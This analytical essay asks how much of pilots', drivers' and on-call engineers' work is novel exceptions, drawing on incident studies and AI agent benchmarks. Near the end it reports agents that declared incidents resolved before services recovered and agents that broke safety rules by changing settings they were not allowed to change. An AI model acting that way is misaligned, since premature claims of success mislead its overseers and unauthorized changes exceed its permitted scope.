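These 20 reports cannot show how common any of this is. Pilots wrote them from memory, often after a stressful flight, and the researchers deliberately picked serious faults. An earlier study of 107 ASRS reports found worse results, with crews handling only about a quarter of the situations well. Its researchers thought training prepared pilots for only a few of the emergencies that occurred.

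### Qantas flight 32

One flight involved all three kinds of emergency. On 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney with 440 passengers. About four minutes after take-off, as the aircraft climbed through 7,000 feet, the crew heard two bangs. An engine had burst, and the debris had damaged the aircraft's structure and systems, including about 650 wires, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013).

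The crew began by following procedure. The aircraft's monitoring system, ECAM, detects faults and displays the steps for dealing with each one. It warned that the engine was overheating, so the crew reduced the engine to idle, shut it down and fired its extinguishers. They received no confirmation that the extinguishers had discharged, because the debris had cut the wiring. Meanwhile, procedures for other systems were accumulating on the screen.

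The crew could return at once, climb or hold. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they circled near the airport while they worked through the list. They told air traffic control that this would take about 30 minutes, but it took about 50.

Some of the information the crew needed was not on the cockpit screens. The second officer went into the cabin to look at the damage, and a Qantas pilot travelling as a passenger pointed to the in-flight entertainment system, where the view from a camera on the tail showed fuel leaking from the left wing.

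The crew overrode the computers twice. They declined to transfer more fuel between tanks because they doubted that the fuel system was intact. The ATSB later found that fuel transferred from the tail would have gone to a damaged tank, and about half of it would have been lost. The landing-distance program also could not easily handle so many failures at once, so the crew used their own judgement to adjust the calculation. The autopilot disconnected twice on the approach, and the captain flew the last 800 feet by hand. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of a 4,000-metre runway, an hour and fifty minutes after take-off, and nobody was hurt.

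Pilots have a strong case here that their work contains variety no task statement conveys. The damage went beyond what the regulators' guidance predicted for a burst engine. It is less clear whether a machine could have coped. The autopilot flew most of the time, ECAM put the work into a sensible order, and the ATSB judged that the crew had followed standard procedures throughout. Airbus later improved the landing program, so at least one of the problems was a fault that software engineers could correct, though they did so after a crew had run into it.

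The crew was also unusually large, with five pilots in the cockpit, two of them because of a training check. The ATSB thought that a crew of the usual size would probably have responded in much the same way, but might have spent longer in the air or dropped less important tasks.

In *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a study for the FAA, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) analysed Qantas Flight 32 and 13 other accidents in which crews prevented a worse outcome. They concluded that hidden faults, unforeseen failures and many alarms at once will probably keep human pilots necessary, even with advanced technology. Because they chose accidents in which the pilots had succeeded, the cases are good evidence of what people can do, but not of how reliably they do it.

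### The ironies of automation

Two of the five accidents that Chandra and colleagues studied, Lion Air 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in 2019, were Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed everyone on board within minutes of take-off. On each flight, a single faulty sensor fed wrong data to an automatic system called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down, as its designers had intended it to do when the data were right.

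People on both sides of the argument can cite these crashes, because automation created the emergency and the pilots failed to deal with it. The Lion Air crew had no training on MCAS. But on the aircraft's previous flight, which had a similar problem, another captain noticed that the two pilots' displays disagreed, flew manually and landed safely. Chandra and colleagues found that the crews in the two crashes were less experienced than those in the three accidents without deaths, but they were also under greater time pressure than most.

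The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Designers often automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks the designers could not automate. The operator has to watch a system that seldom fails, which people are bad at, and take over when it does, which requires skills that fade without practice. Better automation gives the operator less practice, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

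The Flight Deck Automation Working Group found signs of this thirty years later. In more than half of the accidents it reviewed, investigators had judged that the pilots were out of the control loop, meaning too detached from the flying to take over when needed. In about a quarter, the pilots had been overconfident in the automation. More than 60 percent involved an error in flying by hand. Almost every group the researchers interviewed worried that hand-flying skills were declining, but few had direct evidence, because airlines seldom measure those skills.

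Bainbridge's argument weakens the pilots' case, because a person who is badly prepared to take over adds less safety than the 20 percent figure suggests. It also weakens the idea that a pilot matters less with each task the autopilot takes on, because until the autopilot can handle the exceptions too, someone has to stay ready for them while getting less and less practice.

### One pilot or two

Crews contribute to more than 60 percent of fatal accidents in large transport aircraft, but hardly any data exist on the accidents they prevent. NASA and the FAA tried to fill this gap by varying crew size in a simulator. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, reports the results for one of the six failures tested.

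Thirty-six pilots from five airlines flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque. In 18 runs, one of the aircraft's hydraulic systems began leaking near the end of the cruise. Both pilots were at work in six of these runs, and one pilot was alone for the rest of the flight in another six. In the remaining six, one pilot was resting and returned two minutes after the warning.

When both pilots were at work, they took 0.9 minutes on average to start the right checklist, compared with 2.9 and 3.4 minutes in the other two arrangements. Part of the delay came from the experiment's design, because only one of the six pilots with a resting colleague opened the checklist before the colleague came back. Once crews had started the checklist, the time they took to finish it did not differ statistically significantly by crew size.

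Two of the six lone pilots lost track of their altitude. One selected the wrong autopilot mode while trying to enter a holding pattern and dropped almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds before noticing. The other worked on the problem for almost ten minutes with the autopilot off, while the aircraft lost 12,000 feet. The descent was within its clearance, but the pilot had not expected it. All 18 runs ended in a safe landing at Albuquerque.

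Six runs per arrangement is a small sample, and Boeing designed the aircraft for two pilots. The leak was also a predictable emergency, with its own warning lights and checklist. So the experiment mostly measured how much a second pilot helps with the workload, and a machine could provide some of that help. When the failure disconnected the autopilot, a lone pilot had to fly by hand while looking for the right page in a handbook. On an Airbus, the ECAM system would have displayed the procedure.

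As a smaller step than flying alone, manufacturers have proposed that one pilot fly the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps, so that airlines could carry fewer pilots. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, commissioned research on whether this could be as safe as current practice. The conclusion in 2025 was that, with today's cockpits, equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". The main concerns were fatigue, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checks, how to detect that the lone pilot had become incapacitated, and the pilot's need to leave the controls for the toilet.

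Only the cross-checks have much to do with how varied the work is. The other concerns arise because the remaining pilot is human, and they would not apply to an aircraft that could fly without a pilot.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) drew on interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments for their *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. When a problem cut short a period of solo flying, crews said it was difficult to work as a team again, partly because one of them had just woken up. The researchers found no effect of grogginess on performance in the simulator, but few pilots took part, and earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. They could not estimate how well the systems for helping pilots hand over to each other would work, because the manufacturers did not provide details.

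Nobody has shown that one pilot in the cruise is less safe than two. But regulators expect supporters of single-pilot cruise to show that it is as safe, so the lack of proof is enough to hold it up. EASA has shifted its rulemaking to new cockpit technology for two-pilot crews, and says the technology must be shown to benefit them before it considers smaller crews.

### The end of the flight engineer

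Large airliners once carried a third crew member, the flight engineer, who monitored the engines and dealt with their faults. A flight engineer could truthfully have described the work as a series of exceptions. Then manufacturers introduced digital engine controls and displays such as ECAM, which monitored the engines and alerted the pilots to faults. As Chandra and colleagues describe, airlines eliminated the post and went from three crew members to two. O*NET still lists the pilots' occupation as "Airline Pilots, Copilots, and Flight Engineers".

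The American pilots' union had argued that new jets needed a third crew member, the flight engineer, for safety, much as it now argues for a second pilot. A presidential task force disagreed in 1981. Going from two pilots to one is a bigger step, because a lone pilot has nobody on board to catch a mistake or take over after a heart attack. Still, flight engineers lost their jobs even though their work was varied, because software could detect most faults and the two pilots could handle the rest.

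The change may have left crews less prepared for engine problems. A 1998 industry study found that engines had become much more reliable over the previous twenty years, but that accidents in which a crew responded wrongly to an engine problem were as common per flight as before. Crews must therefore have been mishandling a larger share of engine problems. Part of the reason may be that pilots no longer started their careers as flight engineers, a job that had made them experts on engine trouble.

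Newer cockpits seem to have made up for at least some of that lost expertise. In a 2005 study of 476 accidents, pilots responded inappropriately to system failures in 25 percent of cases on older aircraft and 4 percent on the latest ones. In 2013, when crews of two had long been standard, the Flight Deck Automation Working Group reported that the accident rate in commercial aviation was the lowest it had ever been.

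## Drivers: a job economists called hard to automate

Airline pilots have been able to hand most steady flying to an autopilot for decades, but drivers had nothing comparable in 2003, when Autor and colleagues defined routine work. Their table of examples classed truck driving as nonroutine manual work with "limited opportunities for substitution or complementarity", meaning that computers would neither replace truckers nor help them much. Ten years later, forecasters placed driving among the jobs that machines were likely to take over, although the work had hardly changed.

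### The left turn

In a 2004 book, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, gave the more specific example of turning left across oncoming traffic. In a passage that Frey and Osborne quote in *The Future of Employment*, they wrote that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce what a driver does. Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike* explains that at a plain green light, the driver has to find a gap in the oncoming traffic. A driver turning left out of a driveway has to find a gap in the near lane and also avoid the cars already in the lane they are joining.

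Drivers in different places also follow different unwritten rules. Claims Journal's *Teaching Self-Driving Cars Quirky Rules of the Road a Challenge* (2017) describes the "Pittsburgh Left", in which drivers let one oncoming car turn in front of them when the light goes green. Near Ann Arbor, Michigan, rush-hour drivers regularly cross a double yellow line to queue for a freeway. Raj Rajkumar, who led Carnegie Mellon University's research on self-driving cars, called the list of such cases "endless".

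In October 2010, Google announced that it had been testing self-driving cars on public roads. Participants at Frey and Osborne's Oxford workshop labelled taxi drivers, delivery drivers and city bus drivers as fully automatable. In 2016, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* estimated that self-driving vehicles might threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million American jobs. Its economists started with occupations that involve a lot of driving, then used job descriptions, case studies and surveys of planned technology to decide what share of the jobs in each was at risk.

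| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability of automation | White House's share of jobs threatened or altered |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 0.89 | 60–100% |
| School bus drivers | 0.89 | 30–40% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 | 80–100% |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 0.69 | 20–60% |
| City and intercity bus drivers | 0.67 | 60–100% |

Although the two columns measure different things, the occupations should fall in a similar order in both, but they don't. The White House gave school bus drivers a low share because someone still has to look after the children. It gave heavy truck drivers the highest share, even after allowing for their other duties, and these drivers made up more than half of the total. It also warned that the changes might take years or decades.

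Others expected automation sooner. IRU's *Driverless trucks* (2017) summarises a 2017 report by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body. In one scenario, up to 4.4 million of a projected 6.4 million trucking jobs in the United States and Europe would be redundant by 2030. The forum prepared the report with truck makers, haulage firms and the drivers' international union federation, so the estimate did not come only from outsiders. The union federation wanted governments to manage the transition, which gave it a reason to take a large number seriously.

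Levy and Murnane were right that nobody would write down the rules for a left turn, but engineers built cars that could make the turn anyway, partly by training software on examples of driving. Later forecasters saw that a car could drive itself and mistakenly concluded that drivers would soon be out of work, without much evidence on how often the car would need help or who would give it.

### How California counts disengagements

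For years, the best public evidence on how often self-driving cars needed help came from California. Since 2014, the state has required companies with permits to test these cars on its public roads to report their disengagements every year. A disengagement happens when the safety driver at the wheel takes control because of a technical failure or other concern, or when the system switches off. Companies also report how far the cars drove themselves, and where and under what conditions each disengagement happened.

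The usual summary is

miles per disengagement = autonomous test miles ÷ number of disengagements

According to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, Nuro's cars drove 157,561 miles with 244 disengagements in the year to November 2025, an average of 646 miles per disengagement. Waymo, which began as Google's project, averaged 19,234 miles per disengagement, and Amazon's Zoox averaged 60,682.

Waymo was selling rides in driverless cars across much of San Francisco and Los Angeles while Zoox was only starting to offer free ones in San Francisco, yet the reports would make Zoox seem three times as good as Waymo. The California DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the reports are not meant for comparing companies.

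One reason is that companies decide for themselves when a safety driver should step in. Suppose two companies each test the same car for 100,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they take over 50 times. The other tells its drivers to wait until a crash looks likely, and they take over 5 times. The first company reports 2,000 miles per disengagement and the second 20,000, although the cars are identical and the first company tests more carefully. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls disengagements "a messy statistic" because different teams report different things.

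The formula also counts all miles equally, so a company can improve its figure by testing on quiet suburban roads. Some figures are based on very few disengagements. Zoox had only 20, and another ten would have cut its result to about 40,000 miles per disengagement.

The most serious problem is that the reports leave out many miles. Companies don't have to report simulations, tests on private roads or in other states, or, most importantly, driving under a deployment permit, which they need to offer a commercial service. Once a company's cars are good enough for that, much of their driving is no longer reported, and what remains is mostly testing of new vehicles, software and areas. The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) shows that test mileage fell by half in 2024, from more than 9 million miles to 4.5 million, while Waymo's commercial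 service was growing quickly.

Comparing one company's figures over time is not much more reliable. Waymo's earliest figures below come from the trade site The Robot Report, and the rates for 2020 and 2021 come from TechYes's repost of an article from The Verge.

| Year | Waymo's miles per disengagement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5,128 | The Robot Report |
| 2017 | 5,596 | The Robot Report |
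| 2018 | about 11,000 | Robohub |
| 2020 | about 30,000 | TechYes |
| 2021 | about 7,900 | TechYes |
| 2025 | 19,234 | Consumer Watchdog |

Waymo attributed the drop in 2021 to its introduction of a new vehicle. Between 2020 and 2025, it expanded from the Phoenix area to several of the largest American cities, but anyone who had only this table would think it had moved further from driverless service.

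### What the logs predicted

The logs helped identify the leading companies. In early 2019, Robohub's columnist thought only Waymo and General Motors' Cruise had numbers suggesting real capability. In August 2023, those two companies won permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

Two months later, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. Years of disengagement reports had given little reason to expect the accident, because they count the times a safety driver stepped in, and this car didn't have one.

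The logs are also a poor guide to the variety in a driver's day, though they are good evidence of which parts of that variety the machine handles badly. The Robot Report lists the causes of Waymo's 63 disengagements in 2017. In 19, the car made an unwanted manoeuvre, and in 16 it misperceived its surroundings. Another 22 came from hardware or software faults, and in 5 the car wrongly predicted what other road users would do. Only one involved someone driving recklessly. Human drivers meet reckless drivers far more often than once in 350,000 miles, so Waymo's cars must have coped with nearly all of them. The cars often failed where a person would not have noticed anything unusual.

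Claims Journal (2020) reported that companies questioned the value of disengagement data, although it was the only standardised public measure in the United States. In February 2026, the DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports of traffic violations, system failures, cars that get stuck, and hard braking. It defines hard braking as slowing by at least 3 metres per second at a rate above 5 metres per second squared for half a second or more. Several of the new measures would cover commercial driving as well as tests.

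### Driverless taxis and their remote staff

Waymo must also report its commercial rides to the California Public Utilities Commission. According to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, customers requested 3.9 million trips in the last quarter of 2025, 40 percent more than in the previous one, and Waymo fulfilled 95.5 percent of them, or about 285,000 rides a week in California alone. By then Waymo was also carrying paying passengers in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, and it opened in Miami in January 2026.

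Waymo had 7.1 collisions for every 100,000 California trips in that quarter, or one in about 14,000 trips. This rate can't be compared directly with the rate for human drivers, who report few of their minor scrapes. Waymo's researchers tried to make a fair comparison by using crash rates for human drivers in the same cities. Over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, they found 85 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. The exact percentage is uncertain because serious crashes are rare and the company has an interest in the result, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

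These cars still get help from people. When a Waymo car meets something it can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a question to a remote worker, who looks through its cameras and answers or suggests a path. The car keeps control of the steering and brakes and can reject the suggestion. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 of these workers on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars. Even if only half the cars were on the road and every worker was helping one, fewer than one in twenty of those on the road would be getting help at any moment.

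Cruise's chief executive gave a more direct estimate of the machine's exception share in 2023, saying that its cars were getting remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time. At 4 percent, one remote worker could in principle look after 25 cars, if no two needed help at the same time. Cruise's costs were far higher than this suggests. The New York Times reported that it employed about 1.5 people per vehicle, counting everyone who kept the fleet running.

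Taxi drivers were right that city driving involves situations no rulebook covers, and self-driving cars cannot handle all of them. But the people who handle the rest don't need to be in the car, and one person can serve dozens of cars. Taxi drivers are in much the same position as flight engineers were when the two pilots and a computer took over handling faults.

A small remote team is cheap because exceptions usually arrive one at a time, but it can fail when they all arrive together. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker. So many requests came in at once that the answers were late, and cars stood still in the road until the company suspended the service. Human drivers would not have had this problem,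 because each would have dealt with their own junction.

### What truckers do besides driving

Taxi drivers do little except drive. Truck drivers have a stronger case that forecasters overlooked part of their job, though official analysts did not overlook it. O*NET rates checking a load's paperwork, inspecting the cargo to make sure it is secure, and checking the vehicle as the most important tasks for heavy truck drivers.

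In *RoboTruckers* (2021), the sociologist Karen Levy describes more of this work. Truckers keep refrigerated food at the right temperature, carry out safety inspections twice a day, and make repairs. At a delivery point they may unload the freight and talk to customers, or spend hours moving up a queue for a free loading bay. Levy expects machines to take over these duties much later than highway driving.

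Delivery drivers would still have to carry parcels if their vans drove themselves. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found in 2025 that light truck drivers spend 45.9 percent of their workday standing, so driving takes up at most 54 percent of it, and probably less.

Brookings, a research institute, also cites O*NET's survey, in which truck drivers rate their work as less automated than most workers rate theirs. This is weaker evidence, because the survey measures how automated the job is today, not how automated it could become.

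In the best-known defence of truckers' jobs, *Truck-Driving Jobs* (2020), Bureau of Labor Statistics economists Gittleman and Monaco argued that press reports of millions of imminent job losses were overstated because reporters misread the official statistics, truckers do more than drive, and some kinds of trucking are much easier to automate than others. Their summary of the research for a general audience a few months earlier, *Automation Isn't About to Make Truckers Obsolete* (2019), put potential losses at about 450,000 jobs.

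Gittleman and Monaco's estimate of 450,000 jobs, compared with the roughly 3 million cited in many articles, makes no deduction for non-driving work. They first replaced the 3 million with the number of people who drive heavy trucks, about 1.8 million. They then took a quarter of that number, because they calculated that only about a quarter of heavy trucks are used for hauls of 201 miles or more, where companies were concentrating their automation efforts. They listed the non-driving tasks as a further reason for doubt but did not put a number on them.

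It is also not clear that they should have subtracted anything. They pointed out that sensors can detect a low tyre or an unbalanced load but a person still has to fix it, and that person could work at a depot. Many developers planned to use driverless trucks only on the highway between two depots, with human drivers taking the trailers through the city at each end. Depot staff could then do the inspections and paperwork, and the long-haul driver would lose the job even though all the non-driving tasks remained.

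Gittleman and Monaco had a stronger case about short-haul trucking, which provides most of the jobs and is much harder to automate. They concluded that technology would change the industry without eliminating demand for drivers.

### Why driverless trucks came later than driverless taxis

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, five years before Aurora began the first regular driverless truck deliveries on American highways, between Dallas and Houston. Many people had expected trucks to come first, because highways have no pedestrians and few junctions and so are less varied than city streets. One likely reason they didn't is that the difficulty of an exception depends partly on whether the vehicle can safely stop and wait for help. A taxi that stops usually does no worse than block a street. A loaded truck at highway speed takes much longer to stop, and once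 stopped it endangers everyone behind it.

Rare events have also kept appearing after the cars seemed ready. In December 2025, after its cars had covered well over 100 million miles without a driver, Waymo recalled their software because they had driven past stopped school buses in Austin.

Companies responded to such risks by choosing where to operate, which is Herbert Simon's strategy of controlling the environment. Fortune (2022) reported that TuSimple was hauling freight autonomously from Phoenix to Tucson every day, but that self-driving trucks were mostly limited to the Sun Belt, the warm southern states, because they handled snow and fog poorly. Based on 2017 federal data on freight shipments, trucks that could drive themselves on highways in any weather, anywhere in the mainland United States, would affect up to 94 percent of long-haul drivers' hours, compared with 10 percent for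 trucks confined to the southern states where most companies were testing.

The slow opening of new areas is hard to separate from the rare events, since companies open areas slowly mainly because they don't yet trust the cars there. Regulation is easier to isolate. Karen Levy notes that federal trucking rules run to about 600 pages and assume that someone is in the cab. One rule requires the driver of a broken-down truck to get out and set up warning devices on the road. Aurora asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead. Regulators refused in December 2024 but granted a temporary waiver in October 2025. Accidents can also lead to tighter rules. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the state barred the company from testing there.

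Money has been both a reason to automate trucking and an obstacle to it. Karen Levy cites estimates that automated trucks would save more than a dollar a mile, about half of it in wages. A truck without a driver also does not have to stop for rest. But proving the technology was expensive. When a self-driving truck delivered beer over 120 miles in Colorado in 2016, it had a safety driver on board and an escort of four police cars, three company vehicles and two tow trucks. TuSimple, which had a daily run to Tucson, wound down its American business at the end of 2023.

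Non-driving duties probably caused little of the delay in automating long-haul driving, since depot staff could take them over, but they are much of the reason delivery drivers' jobs have been safer from automation than taxi drivers' jobs.

Employment has so far risen in heavy truck driving, the job that the White House considered most threatened. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.68 million drivers in 2015 and about 2 million in 2024, the year before Aurora's first driverless deliveries. A few weeks after those deliveries began, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, but said that this observer was not there to drive.

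## On-call software engineers: how often a failure is new

Waymo's remote workers deal with a car only when it needs help. Similarly, on-call software engineers step in only when the online service they look after fails. Every call is an exception, so the job has variety, but it is less clear how much of that variety is new. If a failure has happened before, someone has probably written down what to do, and following those instructions is routine in the economists' sense.

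### What the engineer on call does

At large software companies, the engineers who build a service usually take turns being on call for it, day and night. *AutoTSG* (Shetty, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes Microsoft's system, which grades incidents from severity 1 (an outage) to severity 4 and alerts the on-call engineer immediately for severity 1 and 2.

An incident is any event that interrupts a service or makes it worse. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, divide the response into four stages. A monitoring program or a user notices a problem (detection), someone assigns it to a team (triage), and the engineer on call works out the cause (diagnosis) and gets the service running again (mitigation). Mitigation often leaves the underlying fault in place for the team to repair later.

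The work is messier than the four stages suggest. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that many alerts are noise or duplicates and that incidents overlap. The engineer has to work out which symptoms belong together and what has recently changed while customers wait.

O*NET has no occupation for on-call engineering. The closest are software developers and network and computer systems administrators. One task statement for administrators covers diagnosing and resolving hardware, software and network problems. One for developers covers modifying software to correct errors. A disk that fills up every month and an attack nobody has seen before both fit the administrators' statement, so a rater can't tell from that statement how often the engineer has instructions to follow.

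Those instructions are called troubleshooting guides. Shetty and colleagues report that Microsoft has more than 50,000 of them, which over 60,000 engineers use every month. *StepFly* (2025) describes a guide for drops in a service's availability. Its first step is to run a 51-line database query, and the engineer interprets the result to decide what to do next. A guide can also end with the conclusion that the problem is outside its scope.

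### One incident in four

The best figure for how often a failure is new comes from the Microsoft service that delivers about 150 billion emails a day. Chen and colleagues collected a year of its incidents, 653 in all, and experienced engineers categorized each one by cause. In 163 of them, or 25 percent, the cause was new and no guide existed.

The categories are fairly narrow. One covers the 27 times servers ran out of network ports, and another covers the 11 times spammers flooded the system with fake customer accounts. One of the new causes was an attack that crashed processes by sending malicious code through a remote administration tool.

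The 25 percent share of new incidents could be too high or too low. It is too high if "new" means new in that year's records, because a failure's first appearance there counts as new even if it had happened in earlier years. It is too low if repeats with the same cause should count as a single incident. Nearly 94 percent of repeats came within 20 days, often because nobody had fixed the original problem. Network trouble that cut off the authentication service, for example, produced 22 incidents in a week. Counting those 22 as one would leave far fewer repeats and raise the new share.

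New causes of failure keep appearing because the services keep changing. Google's *Incident Management with Adrienne Walcer* says that engineers build incidents into their systems, because each new dependency on another service can become unavailable and each new setting can drift away from what the system needs.

### New cause, old remedy

The share of new causes also depends on how finely someone sorts them. In *How to Fight Production Incidents?*, Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues (2022) used much broader categories for incidents in Microsoft Teams, a chat and video service. According to a summary by Satarin (2023), they studied 152 high-severity incidents, of which code bugs caused 27.0 percent, failures in other services that Teams relied on 16.4 percent, infrastructure problems 15.8 percent, deployment errors 13.2 percent and configuration bugs 12.5 percent. Databases, networks and authentication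 accounted for the rest. Under this scheme, a bug that an engineer introduced yesterday falls into the most common category even if nobody has seen that particular bug before.

Ghosh and colleagues also recorded how engineers restored the service, and the results suggest that a new cause is not always a new problem for the engineer. In 22.4 percent of incidents, engineers rolled back a recent change. In 21.1 percent they changed the infrastructure, for example by adding capacity or redirecting traffic. Only 7.9 percent required a code fix and 13.2 percent a configuration fix, although code and configuration bugs had caused about 40 percent of the incidents. An engineer who rolls back an update may not need to know what was wrong with it. Similarly, most of the airline crews with equipment faults diverted or turned back without fixing them.

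A complex cause slowed mitigation in 7.2 percent of incidents, while poor documentation and procedures, slow deployment and manual steps together slowed it in about 30 percent. The reports were unclear about what went wrong with mitigation in another 27.6 percent, so the share with complex causes may be higher. Still, much of the lost time seems to have gone to work that was tedious and, in the economists' sense, routine.

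### When the guide fails

Shetty and colleagues compared severity 1 and 2 incidents in which the engineer opened a guide with those in which nobody did. Mitigation took about 13 hours on average with a guide and 19 without. The guides can't account for the whole difference, because the incidents that have guides tend to be the familiar ones. None of these studies compared how long incidents with new and repeated causes took.

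These times give a very rough idea of the exception share. Suppose that new causes take 19 hours, repeats take 13, and a quarter of incidents are new, as in the email service. New causes then take up

0.25 × 19 / (0.25 × 19 + 0.75 × 13) ≈ 0.33

or a third of the total time. The two sets of incidents are different, and hours until mitigation are only a proxy for hours of work, since several engineers may work on one incident and none on another while they wait for a deployment.

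Over four months, engineers used about 4,800 guides. Six of them were each used for more than 100 incidents, but about half were used for only one. So even among failures that someone had foreseen, a few kinds recur often and many occur only occasionally.

The guides' failure rate is harder to establish. Shetty and colleagues classified 428 comments that engineers had left on the guides. Roughly 32 percent were about missing information, 13 percent about broken links and 11 percent about incorrect instructions. These percentages are not failure rates, because people seldom comment on a guide that worked, and 86 percent of the comments came with a thumbs-down.

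A correct guide is also no help if the engineer can't find it. In *TSG Suggester*, Pan, Ravva and colleagues (2026) tested software that suggests guides, using 314 Microsoft incidents where the engineer had recorded which guide they used. Their best method ranked that guide first for 54.8 percent of the incidents and in the top five for 82.5 percent. Finding the right guide is hard partly because guides describe solutions ("restart the workers") while alerts describe symptoms ("sign-in is slow"). *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) adds that one cause can produce different symptoms, and that similar-looking incidents may have unrelated causes. Engineers therefore need some skill to recognise a repeat.

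Microsoft researchers have also tried having a language model write the guides. Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *FixItFlow*, limited their system to commands that engineers had typed in earlier incidents, so that it could not invent any. Of 26 engineers who rated the results, 61.5 percent found them clear, but only 23.1 percent rated them well for completeness, presumably because engineers knew things that they had never typed into an incident report.

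### What the records leave out

All of these figures describe incidents that somebody wrote up. Satarin notes that Ghosh and colleagues discarded about 35 percent of their incidents because their reviews were incomplete. Pan and colleagues started with more than 30,000 incidents but could use only those with a recorded guide, so by design their test contains no new failures. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Incident Review and Postmortem Best Practices*, a wider group reviews an incident only if its impact was large enough.

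The more detailed studies therefore include few small incidents and few that software fixes by itself. Both kinds are likely to be repeats, so the focus on serious incidents probably makes the work look more novel than it is. But the missing reviews may cover failures that nobody ever understood.

Most of the studies also come from Microsoft, which is unusual in its size and documentation. In Wang, Bansal and colleagues' *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps*, a Microsoft executive writes that at the company's scale, "one in a billion" events are commonplace. A small company has fewer rare events but also fewer guides, and a failure that Microsoft has seen many times may be new to the small company's only engineer.

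### How an AI agent handles an incident

*OpsAgent* (2025) describes how a system of cooperating AI agents at the computer maker Lenovo handled one incident. A monitoring program opened a ticket reporting that requests to an order-processing application had failed repeatedly between 09:10 and 09:20. The system collected the metrics (measurements such as disk use), logs (messages that programs write as they run) and traces (records of each request's path from one program to the next) from those ten minutes and converted them into text for a language model to read.

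Disk use had jumped on one database server, its log contained repeated out-of-space errors, and requests slowed down when they reached it. One agent traced the start of the trouble to 09:12, another proposed a full disk as the cause, and a third identified the server. The agents then checked one another's conclusions against the evidence. For example, they ruled out the ordering program because it had slowed down only after the database did. An engineer received the report, deleted old files and enlarged the disk, and the service recovered. The system stored the confirmed case for later use.

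Lenovo's system leaves the repair to people, but other systems attempt it themselves. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *SREGym* that agents ran about 19 to 28 commands to inspect the system before they changed anything. The agents then typically restarted a program or edited its settings, checked whether the failure had gone away, and tried another explanation if it hadn't.

### Benchmarks from 2026

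The newest test is Fu, Drabla and colleagues' *Incident-Arena* (October 2026). It plants faults in working copies of business software and gives the agent an hour to repair each one. Automatic checks then test whether the service stays healthy under traffic, whether the repair survives a restart, and whether the agent changed anything it was not allowed to. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best result, passing 64.3 percent of its attempts at the 20 tasks at one of its higher reasoning-effort settings. It passed 59 percent across all its settings. Across all ten models, agents passed 47.8 percent of attempts when the failure had a single cause and 31.4 percent when it had several, but the two groups of tasks also differed in the software involved.

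Agents usually found the repair quickly, with a median time of 3.3 minutes to the first correct action. In 55 percent of the runs, the agent made every change in the reference solution, but only 59 percent of those runs passed. In about half of those that failed, the agent declared the incident over before the service had recovered, for instance while a backlog was still clearing. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, sometimes by continuing to adjust a setting it had already corrected. Neither mistake has much to do with whether the fault was new.

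In September, Tian and colleagues tested methods for handling overlapping incidents. They injected about 60 faults in an hour, with about six active at any time, and each lasted only 4 to 12 minutes. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alerts and identifying causes. A fixed set of rules with no language model came second, with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4 percent of the faults in time.

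These results probably understate what agents could do. The two models in the test, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were not the strongest available, each run had a budget of under $8, and real services seldom fail once a minute. One type of agent handled 16.7 percent of faults in runs with five faults, 6.7 percent in runs with ten, and none in the full-length runs. The runs also differed in other ways, but the pattern resembles the San Francisco power cut, when Waymo's remote workers could not keep up with so many requests at once.

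Only *SREGym*, from May 2026, separates familiar from new failures. Of its 90 problems, Clark and colleagues copied 34 from older benchmarks and built 43 on similar patterns. The other 13 involve kinds of failure missing from those benchmarks, such as disk errors or overloads that continue after their trigger is gone. The table compares the copied problems with the 13 new ones, both run without distracting background faults.

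| Agent | Correct diagnosis and repair, familiar | Correct diagnosis and repair, new | Repair alone, familiar | Repair alone, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 60.8% | 28.2% | 71.6% | 74.4% |
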